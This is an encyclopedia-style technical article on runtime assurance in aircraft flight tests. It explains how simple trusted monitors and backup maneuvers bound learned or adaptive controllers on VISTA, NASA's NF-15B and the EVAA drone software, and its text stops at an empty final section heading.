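# Runtime assurance in flight tests of AI pilots and autonomous unmanned aircraft

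## What runtime assurance is and how it limits an untrusted controller

Runtime assurance is a way to operate a vehicle under a controller that nobody has proved safe. A simpler, trusted system monitors the vehicle and overrides or corrects the controller's commands before the vehicle breaks a safety limit, such as a minimum altitude or a maximum load on the wings. Flight-test teams have used versions of the method on research jets, on small drones and on an F-16 flown by neural networks.

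The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2022 tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, describes an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds before onboard software, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), rolled the wings level and pulled up. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces runtime assurance to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha described in 2001 as using "simplicity to control complexity".

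### Why the usual review fails for a learned controller

Aviation authorities normally accept flight software based on evidence that its developers gather before it flies. Under DO-178C, the main software standard, developers trace source code to written requirements, people review the design, and tests exercise the structure of the code.

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by running thousands to millions of simulated trials, scoring each one, and adjusting the weights of a neural network until the scores are high. Engineers do not choose the weights to meet any requirement, so a reviewer cannot trace them back to one. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the machine-learning standard that the two bodies are drafting, lists this lack of traceability among the gaps in current practice, along with people's inability to understand a learned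 design directly.

Structural testing fails for a different reason. A neural network performs much the same multiplications and additions for any input, so a few tests can run nearly all of its code. According to the presentation *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), full coverage is therefore too easy to reach, and it does not reveal unintended behavior or missing requirements.

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) notes that a trained control network typically stays fixed and gives the same output for the same observation. Randomness is therefore a smaller part of the problem than people often suppose, although the page of the drafting group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Control networks are also usually small, with two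 to six hidden layers of 32 to 512 nodes. The difficulty is that a correct output in one situation is weak evidence that the output will be correct in the next. Formal verification could prove mathematically that outputs are correct over a whole range of inputs, but for neural networks it still works only with small state spaces and short time horizons.

Flight hours cannot supply the missing evidence either. Civil aviation limits the most serious failures to about one in a billion flight hours, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to log that many hours.

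In *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues judge neural network controllers "difficult or impossible to certify" under the US military's airworthiness criteria. In civil aviation, the first issue of EUROCAE's ED-324 will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning (on examples with known answers), stop learning before they fly, and perform functions no higher than level C on a criticality scale whose top is A. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second issue. EUROCAE lists the first issue as a draft due at the end of December 2026 and expects a study of the gaps for reinforcement learning in June 2027. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published for comment a concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning, but its first proposed rules leave the technique for later, according to the news site Unmanned Airspace.

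With runtime assurance, developers have to show that the system around the learned controller will catch bad behavior in time, rather than that the controller always behaves well. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the aviation standard for the method, offers this as an alternative or a supplement to evidence gathered at design time. The required rigor does not drop, because if the learned controller's job would demand level A, the parts that guard it need level A as well, Nagarajan and colleagues explain. But there is less to prove, since a fixed pull-up maneuver has far fewer behaviors to examine than a network that can fly a whole mission. The backup does not need to match the abilities of the controller it replaces, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to Simplex.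 Developers can also retrain the network without repeating the proof.

### The parts, and one control cycle

The *primary controller* is the experimental or learned controller that flies the vehicle while the vehicle stays within its limits. The *backup controller* is the simpler, trusted controller or maneuver that takes over when the vehicle nears a limit. A *monitor* checks the vehicle's state against its limits, and the *switching condition* determines when control passes from primary to backup. Names vary in the literature. ASTM calls the primary controller the "complex function" and the backup the "recovery function".

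A common form of the control cycle, which Hobbs and colleagues set out as an algorithm, runs as follows:

1. Sensors supply the vehicle's current state: its position, speed and attitude.
2. The primary controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor calculates the state that this command would produce one time step later.
4. Starting from that predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup maneuver for a fixed number of further steps.
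5. If every simulated point respects the limits, and the last one lies in a region where the vehicle can remain safely, the proposed command goes through unchanged. Otherwise the backup controller's command goes to the actuators.

The cycle then repeats, ten times a second in the tutorial's simulations. The region in step 5 depends on the vehicle. A drone that can hover may stop in a clear spot, while a fixed-wing aircraft needs something like a circle it can keep flying.

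Suppose the backup controller would work from the aircraft's current state. The monitor passes a new command only if the backup would still work from the state that follows. Otherwise, the backup flies the path that the monitor has already checked. In both cases, the aircraft still has a working backup at the next step. This reasoning does not depend on how the primary controller picked its command, so the method can tolerate a neural network that nobody understands. It does depend on a safe starting state and on a simulation that matches the real aircraft.

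Designers must also decide when to return control to the untrusted controller. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the switching condition clears, which can produce chatter, rapid switching between controllers that wears out actuators. A latched system keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its maneuver until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. In many test programs, the backup is a human *safety pilot*, who takes control after a *safety trip* automatically disconnects the experimental system at a monitored limit.

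### Why the switch must come before the limit

A vehicle can be within all its limits and still be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has hit nothing yet but cannot brake in time. They distinguish allowed states, which break no limit now, from the smaller set of safe states, from which a given controller can keep the vehicle within its limits from then on. For a car at distance d from the wall with maximum braking deceleration a, the safe states are those with speed no greater than √(2ad), so better brakes enlarge the set. The switch to the backup controller must happen while the vehicle is still in a safe state.

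Take an aircraft flying at V = 200 m/s and descending at 30 degrees towards an altitude floor. Its backup maneuver is a wings-level pull-up at n = 4, meaning that the wings produce lift equal to four times the aircraft's weight. Roughly one of those four g offsets gravity, and the other three bend the flight path upwards along an arc of radius

R = V²/(g(n − 1)) = 40,000/(9.81 × 3) ≈ 1,360 m.

The aircraft loses R(1 − cos 30°), or about 180 m, of altitude before its path becomes level. If the pull-up starts one second after the monitor's detection, the aircraft loses another 100 m, because it is sinking at 200 × sin 30° = 100 m/s. The monitor must therefore switch controllers at least 280 m above the floor to keep the aircraft from sinking below it.

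The right trigger altitude depends on the approach. At 60 degrees, the same calculation gives about 850 m, and the radius grows with the square of the speed.

The example assumes constant speed, still air, a flat floor, perfect measurements, wings already level, and the full 4 g from the moment the pull-up begins. It also ignores how gravity's pull across the flight path changes as the nose comes up. Accounting for that change reduces the altitude lost in the pull-up to about 178 m, so this simplification slightly overestimates the loss, which is safe. The other assumptions can underestimate it. For example, a banked aircraft has to roll level first, and it loses roughly another 100 m for each second of rolling. Real systems add a margin for such errors.

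Too much margin is also a problem, because a system that intervenes early interferes with the flying. The F-16's Auto GCAS uses a 5 g pull, which in this example would lose about 140 m of height, compared with 180 m for the 4 g pull. To decide how late the system should act, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots dive at the ground and begin an aggressive recovery when they reached the edge of their comfort. Under the resulting criterion, a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 4 g example, that leaves a window between about 280 and 430 m above the floor. One pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

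ASTM applies the same reasoning by defining two boundaries. The outer one is the actual limit, and if the aircraft crosses it, the runtime assurance system has failed, whatever the primary controller did. The inner one is the trigger threshold, which designers must place to allow for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. They must also restrict operation to conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the misbehavior and at least one backup can handle it.

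### Switching or adjusting, by formula or by simulation

Hobbs and colleagues sort runtime assurance systems into four categories, based on how the monitor identifies safe states and how the system intervenes. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses the same categories.

An *explicit* monitor checks the state against a region that engineers worked out beforehand. In the pull-up example, it switches to the backup when the height above the floor falls to R(1 − cos γ) + τV sin γ, where γ is the descent angle and τ the delay. An *implicit* monitor instead simulates the backup maneuver in each cycle, as in the five steps above. Explicit checks need little computing in flight, but for a complicated vehicle the region may be very hard to derive, or much smaller than necessary. Simulation handles changing surroundings better, but its forecasts become less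 reliable the further ahead they run.

*Switching* replaces the primary controller's command outright. *Optimization* looks for the permitted command closest to the one the primary controller asked for, and so belongs among the *safety filters*, which adjust or blend commands instead of handing over control. Formally, the filter minimizes ‖u − u_des‖², where u_des is the desired command and u the one it sends, subject to a condition on a safety margin h:

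dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here α is an increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

In the pull-up example, let h be the aircraft's height above the lowest point from which a 4 g pull-up would still clear the floor, ignore the delay, and set α(h) to h per second. If the primary controller keeps commanding a straight 30-degree descent, the filter starts to act when h is 100 m. It requires 2.5 g when h is 50 m and the full 4 g when h is zero. A switching system would do nothing until h reached zero, then pull 4 g at once.

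| | Switching | Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit monitoring** | Hands over at the edge of a precomputed region. Used for keeping road vehicles in lane and resolving conflicts between aircraft. | Picks the nearest command that keeps the vehicle in a precomputed region. Used for robot swarms. |
| **Implicit monitoring** | Hands over when the simulated backup would no longer work after the next step. Used in Auto GCAS. | Picks the nearest command that keeps the simulated backup path safe. Used for robot arms and fixed-wing collision avoidance. |

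On a simulated vehicle approaching a wall, all four designs allowed much the same operating region, though the optimizing ones were a little more cautious. The choice therefore depends largely on engineering considerations. A switch with a preplanned maneuver is easier to verify and for a pilot to anticipate. An optimizing filter intervenes more smoothly and, as Hobbs and colleagues noted in 2026, can enforce several limits together, but it requires more computation.

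### Unwritten limits, bad data and unfinished tasks

Runtime assurance can keep a learned component's surprises from affecting safety, as Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims, only when those surprises would break a limit someone wrote down. A monitor programmed with only an altitude floor will pass a command that steers the aircraft into another aircraft above it. For this reason, *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, by Neogi, Young and Dill, lists as its first precondition that engineers can state the safety properties clearly. The backup can also break an unwritten limit. To prevent this, Auto GCAS has rules against activating during landing or aerial refueling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident, and its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing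 collisions.

Wrong sensor data defeats the method more directly. If the altimeter in the pull-up example reads 100 m too high, the monitor triggers at an indicated 280 m when the true height is only 180 m. The aircraft then bottoms out 100 m below the floor, with every component working as designed. Checking that readings fall within a plausible range would miss the error, but comparing them with an independent sensor might catch it. ASTM requires consistency checks on all data that reach the monitor. A failed navigation unit could in principle make Auto GCAS roll inverted and pull towards the ground, so the system blocks its own maneuver when it detects a fault in equipment it relies on.

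Runtime assurance does not ensure that an aircraft completes its task. If the primary controller dives toward the altitude floor every minute, a good monitor will keep the aircraft safe, but the aircraft will get nothing done. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing filters mostly protect the vehicle from hazards such as collisions, without checking whether it can still reach its checkpoints with the resources it has left. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues advise leaving out runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the job, since every monitor and switch adds a part that can fail.

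## Test aircraft that hand control back to a pilot, 1990s to 2000s

By the mid-1990s the US Air Force had a test jet with all the main parts of a runtime assurance system. It was a variable-stability aircraft, which means its computers could make it respond like another aircraft while its original controls stayed ready for recovery. Manufacturers use such aircraft to test the handling of designs that have not flown yet, and test pilot schools use them for teaching.

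The NF-16D VISTA (Variable-stability In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft) was a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that first flew in April 1992. The briefing *VISTA*, by two of the jet's program managers (Thurling and Landers, 2001), lists the F-22 and India's Light Combat Aircraft among the designs the jet imitated in 1996. It moved to the Air Force Test Pilot School in California in October 2000. *Flight and Aerospace Research* (Weingarten, 2004) counts 334 flights by the jet from 1999 to 2001.

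### How one aircraft imitates another

The imitation works through feedback. Suppose the F-16's roll rate p changes according to

dp/dt = −ap + bδ,

where δ is the deflection of the ailerons, b measures how strongly they act, and a measures how quickly a roll dies out by itself. To imitate an aircraft with a different damping a′ and a different response b′ to the stick position s, the computers read p from the sensors and command

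δ = [(a − a′)p + b′s] / b.

Substituting this into the first equation gives dp/dt = −a′p + b′s, which is how the other aircraft would roll. VISTA's computers do the equivalent for pitch, yaw, and the vertical and fore-and-aft forces. They can also run an experimental control law, which then acts as the primary controller.

These computers form a second flight control system alongside the F-16's normal one. This second system has essentially full authority over the tail, ailerons, rudder, flaps and thrust (Bailey and Landers, 1998, *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development*). Its commands reach the actuators through the F-16's own flight control computer, and both the automatic monitors and the safety pilot can cut them off. The evaluation pilot, who need not be qualified on the F-16, sits in front. The safety pilot sits behind with all the primary controls and can take over at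 any time.

This separation allowed the engineers to treat the experimental software as not critical to flight safety. Thurling and Landers told prospective users that the engineers could change it and be ready to fly again in less than an hour. In 2016, when students tested a control law that adapts to damage, Chris Cotting of the Test Pilot School told Ball that a team could design a control law, try it in a simulator and fly it on the same day, a process that would normally take months (*VISTA gives TPS clearer view of new flight control system*).

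Calspan, which helped develop VISTA, flies Learjets that work the same way, with the safety pilot in the left seat. *View from the Cockpit* (2009), a pilot's memoir, describes one that had 128 stored configurations and returned control to the safety pilot whenever it exceeded preset limits. In 2015 the Test Pilot School used a Learjet for the first piloted flights of the same adaptive control law. According to the Advanced Controls Research Lab's *Learjet* page, the aircraft's feedback loops imitated 16 kinds of altered or damaged aircraft, and the control law had no direct information about those loops. The simulation computers that created these conditions also protected the aircraft. Norris (2016), in *Adaptive Safety System Flies On Variable Stability F-16*, describes them locking out the research controller and returning control to the safety pilot when a problem arose.

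### What happens in a safety trip

VISTA's safety-trip system dates from the late 1990s, and the Air Force left it unchanged when it upgraded the jet in 2022 to carry AI pilots. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, gives the sequence:

1. While the experimental controller flies, the system monitors more than 200 limits.
2. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controller.
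3. It then stabilizes the aircraft, which responds like an F-16 again.
4. The safety pilot takes control.

Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the outlet that a trip can be "disconcerting". The pilot almost has to pause for a breath, because the aircraft at first still seems to be heading for trouble and recovers only gradually. Disconnecting a controller removes its commands at once, but the aircraft keeps the pitch rate, roll rate and speed they produced. With the experimental system engaged, VISTA is limited to 440 knots, 16 degrees angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and loads between −2.44 and +6.8 g. The basic F-16 can go somewhat beyond these limits.

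Gray added that every test of an AI pilot on the aircraft had been rated "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. The rating applies to the trips, airframe and safety pilot together.

### A network that kept learning in flight

VISTA had carried an adaptive controller as early as 1996. The controller estimated the aircraft's characteristics in flight while the computers simulated the loss of one horizontal tail surface, and the aircraft handled well enough to land. NASA went further with its Intelligent Flight Control System program, which ran from 1999 to 2009 on the NF-15B, an F-15 with canards (small wings ahead of the main ones). *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural networks estimated the aircraft's aerodynamics in the first phase, but the flight controls did not make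 full use of the estimates in flight. In flights from 2006 to 2008, a learning network helped control the aircraft. NASA wanted the network to keep a damaged aircraft flyable without information about what had broken.

The network did not fly the aircraft alone. A reference model first translated the pilot's stick movements into the response that a well-behaved aircraft would give. A second stage used simplified equations of motion to work out which control-surface movements would produce that response, and a conventional feedback loop corrected the remaining error. Three networks, one each for roll, pitch and yaw, added a further correction:

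correction = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + …

The b terms are inputs such as the pilot's command, the tracking error and the angle of attack, and the w terms are adjustable weights. The networks updated each weight 80 times a second at the rate

dw/dt = −G(eb + L|e|w),

where e is the error signal and G sets the speed of learning. The first term changes the weights that are associated with the error. The second pulls them back towards zero so that they do not grow without limit. To stop the networks from reacting to trivial errors, engineers added dead zones, ranges of error that cause no learning. They set these at 120 percent of the errors seen in moderately aggressive maneuvers without a failure.

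This network is far simpler than the multi-layer ones that reinforcement learning produces, but it was harder to check in one respect, because its weights changed in flight depending on what the aircraft had been doing for the past few minutes. A mathematical proof guaranteed that the weights and tracking errors would stay bounded, but not that a pilot would like how the aircraft handled.

### Limiting the aircraft's motion, then the network's commands

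The network ran on a single computer with no duplicate to check it, so the main worry was a hardover, a fault that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. The project pilots also required that a disconnection never jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight.

The first safeguard returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws if its state went outside set limits, for example if the angle of attack left the range from −4 to 12 degrees, sideslip passed 5 degrees, or altitude left the band from 15,000 to 35,000 feet. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) reports that when engineers simulated a hardover that pitched the nose up, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, as intended, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a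 roll hardover, the engineers judged the aircraft's response unacceptable, but the monitor never acted because the sideways acceleration did not reach its limit.

The engineers then added a limit on the network's output, which they called a floating limiter. It places a window around the network's current command. Inside the window, the command may change as fast as the actuators can follow. The window drifts slowly to re-center itself on the command, so the network can still build up the large, steady correction that a damaged aircraft needs. If the command runs into the window's edge, three things happen:

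- The limiter holds the command to the speed at which the window drifts.
- The network stops learning.
- A timer starts, and if the command stays at the edge for 0.10 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the system disconnects the network.

A command beyond a wider outer range disconnects it immediately. The window is tight at first. After a simulated failure, it changes for about three seconds so that the network can respond, then switches to a third setting.

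With this limiter, the same simulated hardovers produced about 2.3 g. In another simulation, with the canards malfunctioning, the limiter cut the peak from 11 g to about 2.5 g. It also kept the load on the forward fuselage below 80 percent of the design limit, when the load would otherwise have exceeded 200 percent. The team checked each maneuver by injecting hardovers at half-second intervals, one per run, so a 20-second maneuver needed 40 runs. They did not fly a condition that went over 80 percent unless reruns with recorded pilot inputs cleared it.

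The output limiter works sooner because it catches a bad command before the aircraft has responded to it. But it cannot detect whether a command suits the situation. A wrong command stays inside the drifting window if it grows slowly enough, or if it is small and swings quickly back and forth. The limiter also cannot detect when the aircraft is too low or too fast, so NASA kept the state limits as well. Another drawback was that it sometimes disconnected the network in simulated maneuvers with the largest failures. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that aggressive flying set it off a few times in the air, though normal flying did not.

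Neither safeguard measured structural loads, which could break the aircraft. The team tried to install a model that predicted 45 loads across the airframe, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. They instead used it on the ground to plan flights and monitor them in real time. In retrospect, Bomben and colleagues judged the model too inaccurate for onboard use anyway. Measured loads mostly stayed below 70 percent of the design limit, though aileron loads reached 84 percent in a few cases.

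### What the flights measured

The first kind of simulated failure froze the left stabilator, one of the two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling back on the stick then raised the nose with half the usual force and also rolled the aircraft. The second kind changed how the canards responded to angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable in pitch.

Two pilots flew each condition with the network off and on, then rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best, 10 is worst, and anything below 4 is satisfactory. The ratings below are for holding a precise position in formation with another jet, and come from Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. The trim position is the surface's position in steady flight.

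| Left stabilator | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 2 | not rated | 2 | not rated |
| Frozen at trim | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| Frozen 2° from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | pitch 4, roll 7 |
| Frozen 4° from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | pitch 4, roll 4 |

The network brought no consistent improvement. With the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish when the network was on. Flight data showed that the network had made the pitch response faster and cut the unwanted roll by about 30 percent. Pilot B, flying with the same failure, ran into a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it rolling back and forth.

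Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation mainly to a single weight that fed roll motion into the pitch command. This reduced the coupling between the two axes but distorted the roll response. In their model, changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.50 restored a normal response. That weight did not change in flight because the roll errors, even during the oscillation, stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to keep the network from learning too much. Neither the state limits nor the floating limiter tested for poor handling, so a network could stay within both and still make the aircraft harder to fly.

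The network had mixed results in a harder task than formation flying, tracking another jet through a 3 g turn. Pilot A found it easier to bring the gunsight onto the target with the network on. But with the stabilator frozen 2 degrees from trim, pilot B's ratings for fine tracking worsened from about 3 to 6 in both axes. Bomben and colleagues concluded that the network made the aircraft with a frozen stabilator much more prone to oscillation in pitch.

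The pilots were also adapting. Pilot A rated the frozen stabilator a 5 on first encountering it, but a fault in a control channel ended that flight before the network could be tested. On a later flight, the same failure received a 3 with the network still off. The pilots had begun, without noticing, to push the stick diagonally to cancel the roll, which left less for the network to improve and changed the errors from which it learned. Bomben and colleagues suggested bringing in guest pilots who had not practiced on the smaller failures. With two pilots and so few repetitions, a one-point difference between ratings is weak evidence either way.

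The network succeeded more clearly with the canard failures. In the 2006 flights these were milder than the simulator had predicted, so later flights used more severe ones. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports that, at one severe setting, the gain margin was 1.7 decibels without the network and 5.0 with it. The pitch control loop could therefore lose about 44 percent of its strength before the aircraft became unstable, up from 18 percent.

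But the network's weights kept changing when the pilot repeated a test that involved moving the stick back and forth at rising frequency, and one weight reached its limit. The network was still strengthening the control loop, which brought the response closer to the reference model but reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warned that this could eventually set off vibrations in the airframe. The system did not measure its stability margin, so it would start to correct the problem only once oscillations began.

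### What the designers thought they could prove

VISTA's managers promoted it as a way to reduce risk. Thurling and Landers argued that because a pilot aboard could take over, a planning error need not end a program, and testers could explore failures more aggressively. They also argued that tests of software for unmanned aircraft would need no flight termination system.

Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005) called an evaluation on VISTA "equivalent to flying the prototype". That could be true only as far as the simulation matched the prototype. Thurling and Landers noted that VISTA's own actuators affected the time delay when it simulated another aircraft. In their procedure, engineers compared VISTA's responses with reference data from the customer before the evaluation flights.

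NASA's engineers drew narrower conclusions. Larson and colleagues presented the NF-15B arrangement as a safe and economical way to investigate experimental controllers, and Bosworth called the flights an "initial flight evaluation". Bomben and colleagues reported that the network had needed a great deal of tuning, much of it in the piloted simulator, to perform well across the flight envelope, which they said "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". The flights tested only failures that the team had chosen and rehearsed.

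The NF-15B retired in January 2009. According to Emami and colleagues, NASA's next project in the field, Integrated Resilient Aircraft Control, looked for simpler adaptive controllers that engineers could verify more thoroughly. Naira Hovakimyan of the University of Illinois co-developed the control law that VISTA flew in 2016. She still hoped such flights would bring adaptive control closer to certification, and she expected its first production uses to be on unmanned aircraft.

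## NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture and its rules for conflicting monitors, 2012 to 2023

VISTA and the NF-15B always had a pilot aboard who could take control near a limit. An unmanned aircraft out of radio contact has nobody to take over, so it needs an automatic recovery for each hazard: the ground, other traffic, an engine failure, or a geofence (a boundary in space that the vehicle must stay inside or outside). Two recoveries can require opposite maneuvers. Mark Skoog, NASA's principal investigator for autonomy, described such a case in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021). One monitor turns the aircraft away from traffic and towards rocks, and another turns it back towards the traffic to avoid the rocks.

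NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) settles conflicts between monitors by comparing the harm that would follow from refusing control to each one. The project grew out of the F-16's Auto GCAS. Between 2012 and 2017, the team restructured that software to fit any type of vehicle, according to Hook and Skoog in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*.

### Single-purpose monitors and interchangeable couplers

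Skoog argued that one monitor covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as the AI it monitored. EVAA therefore limits each monitor to a single safety function, much as a pilot checks the ground and then the traffic. Hook and Skoog considered several simple systems more robust and easier to verify than one complex system. An ASTM working group drew on their approach when it wrote the runtime assurance standard.

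Like Auto GCAS, each monitor predicts possible escape paths and requests a maneuver when one becomes necessary. By 2021 the same code handled terrain, obstacles, other aircraft and airspace boundaries. Sharing code leaves less to check, but an error in it could disable all those protections at once.

The monitors request maneuvers, such as a climbing left turn, rather than moving the control surfaces themselves. A *coupler* translates each request into commands for the aircraft's existing autopilot, and another coupler translates incoming sensor data. The project's report, *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), describes the coupler as a layer that hides the details of the particular aircraft from the rest of EVAA. To move the software to a new aircraft, engineers change the couplers and the model of the aircraft's performance.

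The *flight executive* coordinates the monitors. It checks the system's health and the consistency of its data, and it contains the *Moral Compass*, which selects the function that gets control. Hook and Skoog also added a second switch for degraded equipment. It can replace the mission's guidance with an emergency function, such as a forced landing, while the collision monitors keep working. An aircraft gliding towards a field can still avoid a tower.

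### How the Moral Compass settles a conflict

Each monitor uses a shared set of *rules of behavior* to calculate the consequence of being refused control. The Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence. It only compares the results, so all the weighting comes from the rules.

NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* ranks people first, then property, then the mission. An unmanned aircraft that hits the ground normally damages property, but one that hits another aircraft can kill people. In the example of the traffic and the rocks, the traffic monitor would therefore take priority, even if the drone then struck the rocks. NASA acknowledged that EVAA might sometimes allow an unmanned aircraft to be destroyed to protect a piloted one. The project team also wanted to put EVAA in piloted light aircraft, where the rules would need finer distinctions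 than the one between people and property because either collision could kill people.

The project flight-tested a simpler conflict. Skoog illustrates it in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* with a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. Control passed among waypoint following, the geofence and ground collision avoidance. The table shows how this can happen, using invented scores of 1 for leaving the planned route, 10 for entering the no-fly zone and 100 for hitting the obstacle. A safety function's score is zero unless the aircraft is about to break that function's limit.

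| Situation | Waypoint following | Geofence | Ground collision avoidance | Function in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the route, clear of both hazards | 1 | 0 | 0 | Waypoint following |
| Route about to enter the no-fly zone | 1 | 10 | 0 | Geofence |
| Turn away from the zone leads to the obstacle | 1 | 10 | 100 | Ground collision avoidance |
| Clear of the obstacle, still at the zone's edge | 1 | 10 | 0 | Geofence |
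| Clear of both hazards again | 1 | 0 | 0 | Waypoint following |

In the third row, the two functions conflict. The geofence function would continue the turn, but ground collision avoidance takes over and steers the drone clear of the obstacle, even if it cuts through a corner of the no-fly zone. If the zone covered a crowd, entering it would put people at risk, so the geofence might warrant the higher score, which could reverse the outcome.

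Neither monitor needs any information about the other, so monitors are easy to add or remove. But the winning monitor's maneuver may cause the hazard that the other monitor is meant to prevent. In the fourth row, the geofence function could turn the drone back towards the obstacle, and control could then alternate between the two functions. Skoog's diagram of a later version includes "non-viable maneuvers by consequence" in the selection process, which suggests that the software could also look for a maneuver acceptable to more than one monitor.

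### Flights on small drones

NASA first developed EVAA in its Traveler project, between 2015 and 2017. The team imagined a drone that would respond to an emergency call by planning its own route, filing a flight plan and delivering medical supplies to someone stranded in the wilderness. *NASA's Traveler To Demo 'Trustworthy' UAS Autonomy* (2016) describes two test vehicles, a quadcopter and a flying wing called Elissa, which could take off vertically, had a 60-inch span and weighed up to 9 pounds. EVAA ran on a processor like the one in a Samsung smartphone.

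The team planned a test range at NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California, with telephone poles, a 140-foot tower and an old space shuttle hangar as obstacles. Skoog said nobody would care if an aircraft hit the hangar. The forced landing system would carry a map of risks on the ground so that it could choose the safest place to land, or to crash if it couldn't land.

EVAA flights began in May 2017, two months after the team finished the code. The team wanted to find out how monitors that were not integrated with each other would interact in the air. Skoog listed the resolution of conflicting monitors among the accomplishments, so the arbitration worked in at least the staged case with the no-fly zone and the obstacle. But his presentation omits the number of attempts, the clearances from the obstacle and the failure rate. And the monitors were overriding an ordinary waypoint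 follower, which is far more predictable than a learned controller.

The original plan was more ambitious. In *Traveler*, Skoog set goals of flying outside restricted airspace in early 2017 and flying part of a mission without a radio link or a safety pilot in early 2018. Hook and Skoog's later history of the work doesn't mention either flight.

### Why Resilient Autonomy moved to simulators

In 2019 the US Department of Defense funded further work on EVAA under the name Resilient Autonomy, which NASA led with the participation of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The main test aircraft was to be the HQ-90, a drone of about 120 pounds that takes off vertically and then flies on wings for 12 hours or more. NASA's *Autonomous Systems* describes plans to fly a drone in the summer of 2021 from Armstrong to Camp Roberts, a National Guard post in central California, while avoiding terrain,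 obstacles and other aircraft. Further flights between Edwards and China Lake would test whether EVAA could respond to new hazards, abandon a mission and return to base.

The team divided the software into four builds:

1. EVAA reads the sensors but cannot control the aircraft.
2. A pilot or ground operator throws a switch, and EVAA performs one of its avoidance maneuvers.
3. The ground and air collision monitors decide for themselves when to start a maneuver.
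4. Further monitors handle forced landings, geofences, separation from traffic and equipment health.

California's stay-at-home order came as the team was preparing to flight-test the second build. Engineers moved the work to simulators in their homes, connected to the actual EVAA flight hardware. In a demonstration held over Microsoft Teams, the software lead flew with a joystick while the simulator generated the sensor signals, and EVAA interrupted when it detected a hazard. One person had to do the jobs of both the pilot and the ground support staff.

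The HQ-90 flights with EVAA apparently never took place. NASA staff assembled the aircraft in October 2020, and in May 2021 Aviation Week still expected flight tests later that year. In its closing account of the project, NASA said that the pandemic had "kept the team from completing flight tests". That could mean the tests had started, but NASA's accounts describe no EVAA flight on the HQ-90. The team did fly parts of the wider project on other aircraft, testing the ground collision monitor on a Lancair light aircraft beginning in 2019 and collecting navigation data with an Alta 8 drone in March 2021.

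NASA reported that in simulation EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small unmanned aircraft. The forced landing system performed as well as or better than a human pilot flying within line of sight, at least in rural and wilderness areas. The team did field checks on many of the landing sites that the system chose. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* claims that EVAA could resolve complex situations in ways that "could exceed human capabilities".

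Simulation can cover many more encounters than a flight program can, and nobody gets hurt when a monitor fails, but the later builds depended on measurements that the second build was supposed to make in flight. Nelson Brown, the project's chief engineer, explained that those flights would show how the aircraft and autopilot behaved, and so how much space each avoidance maneuver needed. Without them, the collision monitors had to time their escapes using a simulated aircraft.

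### On two helicopters, a host for other software

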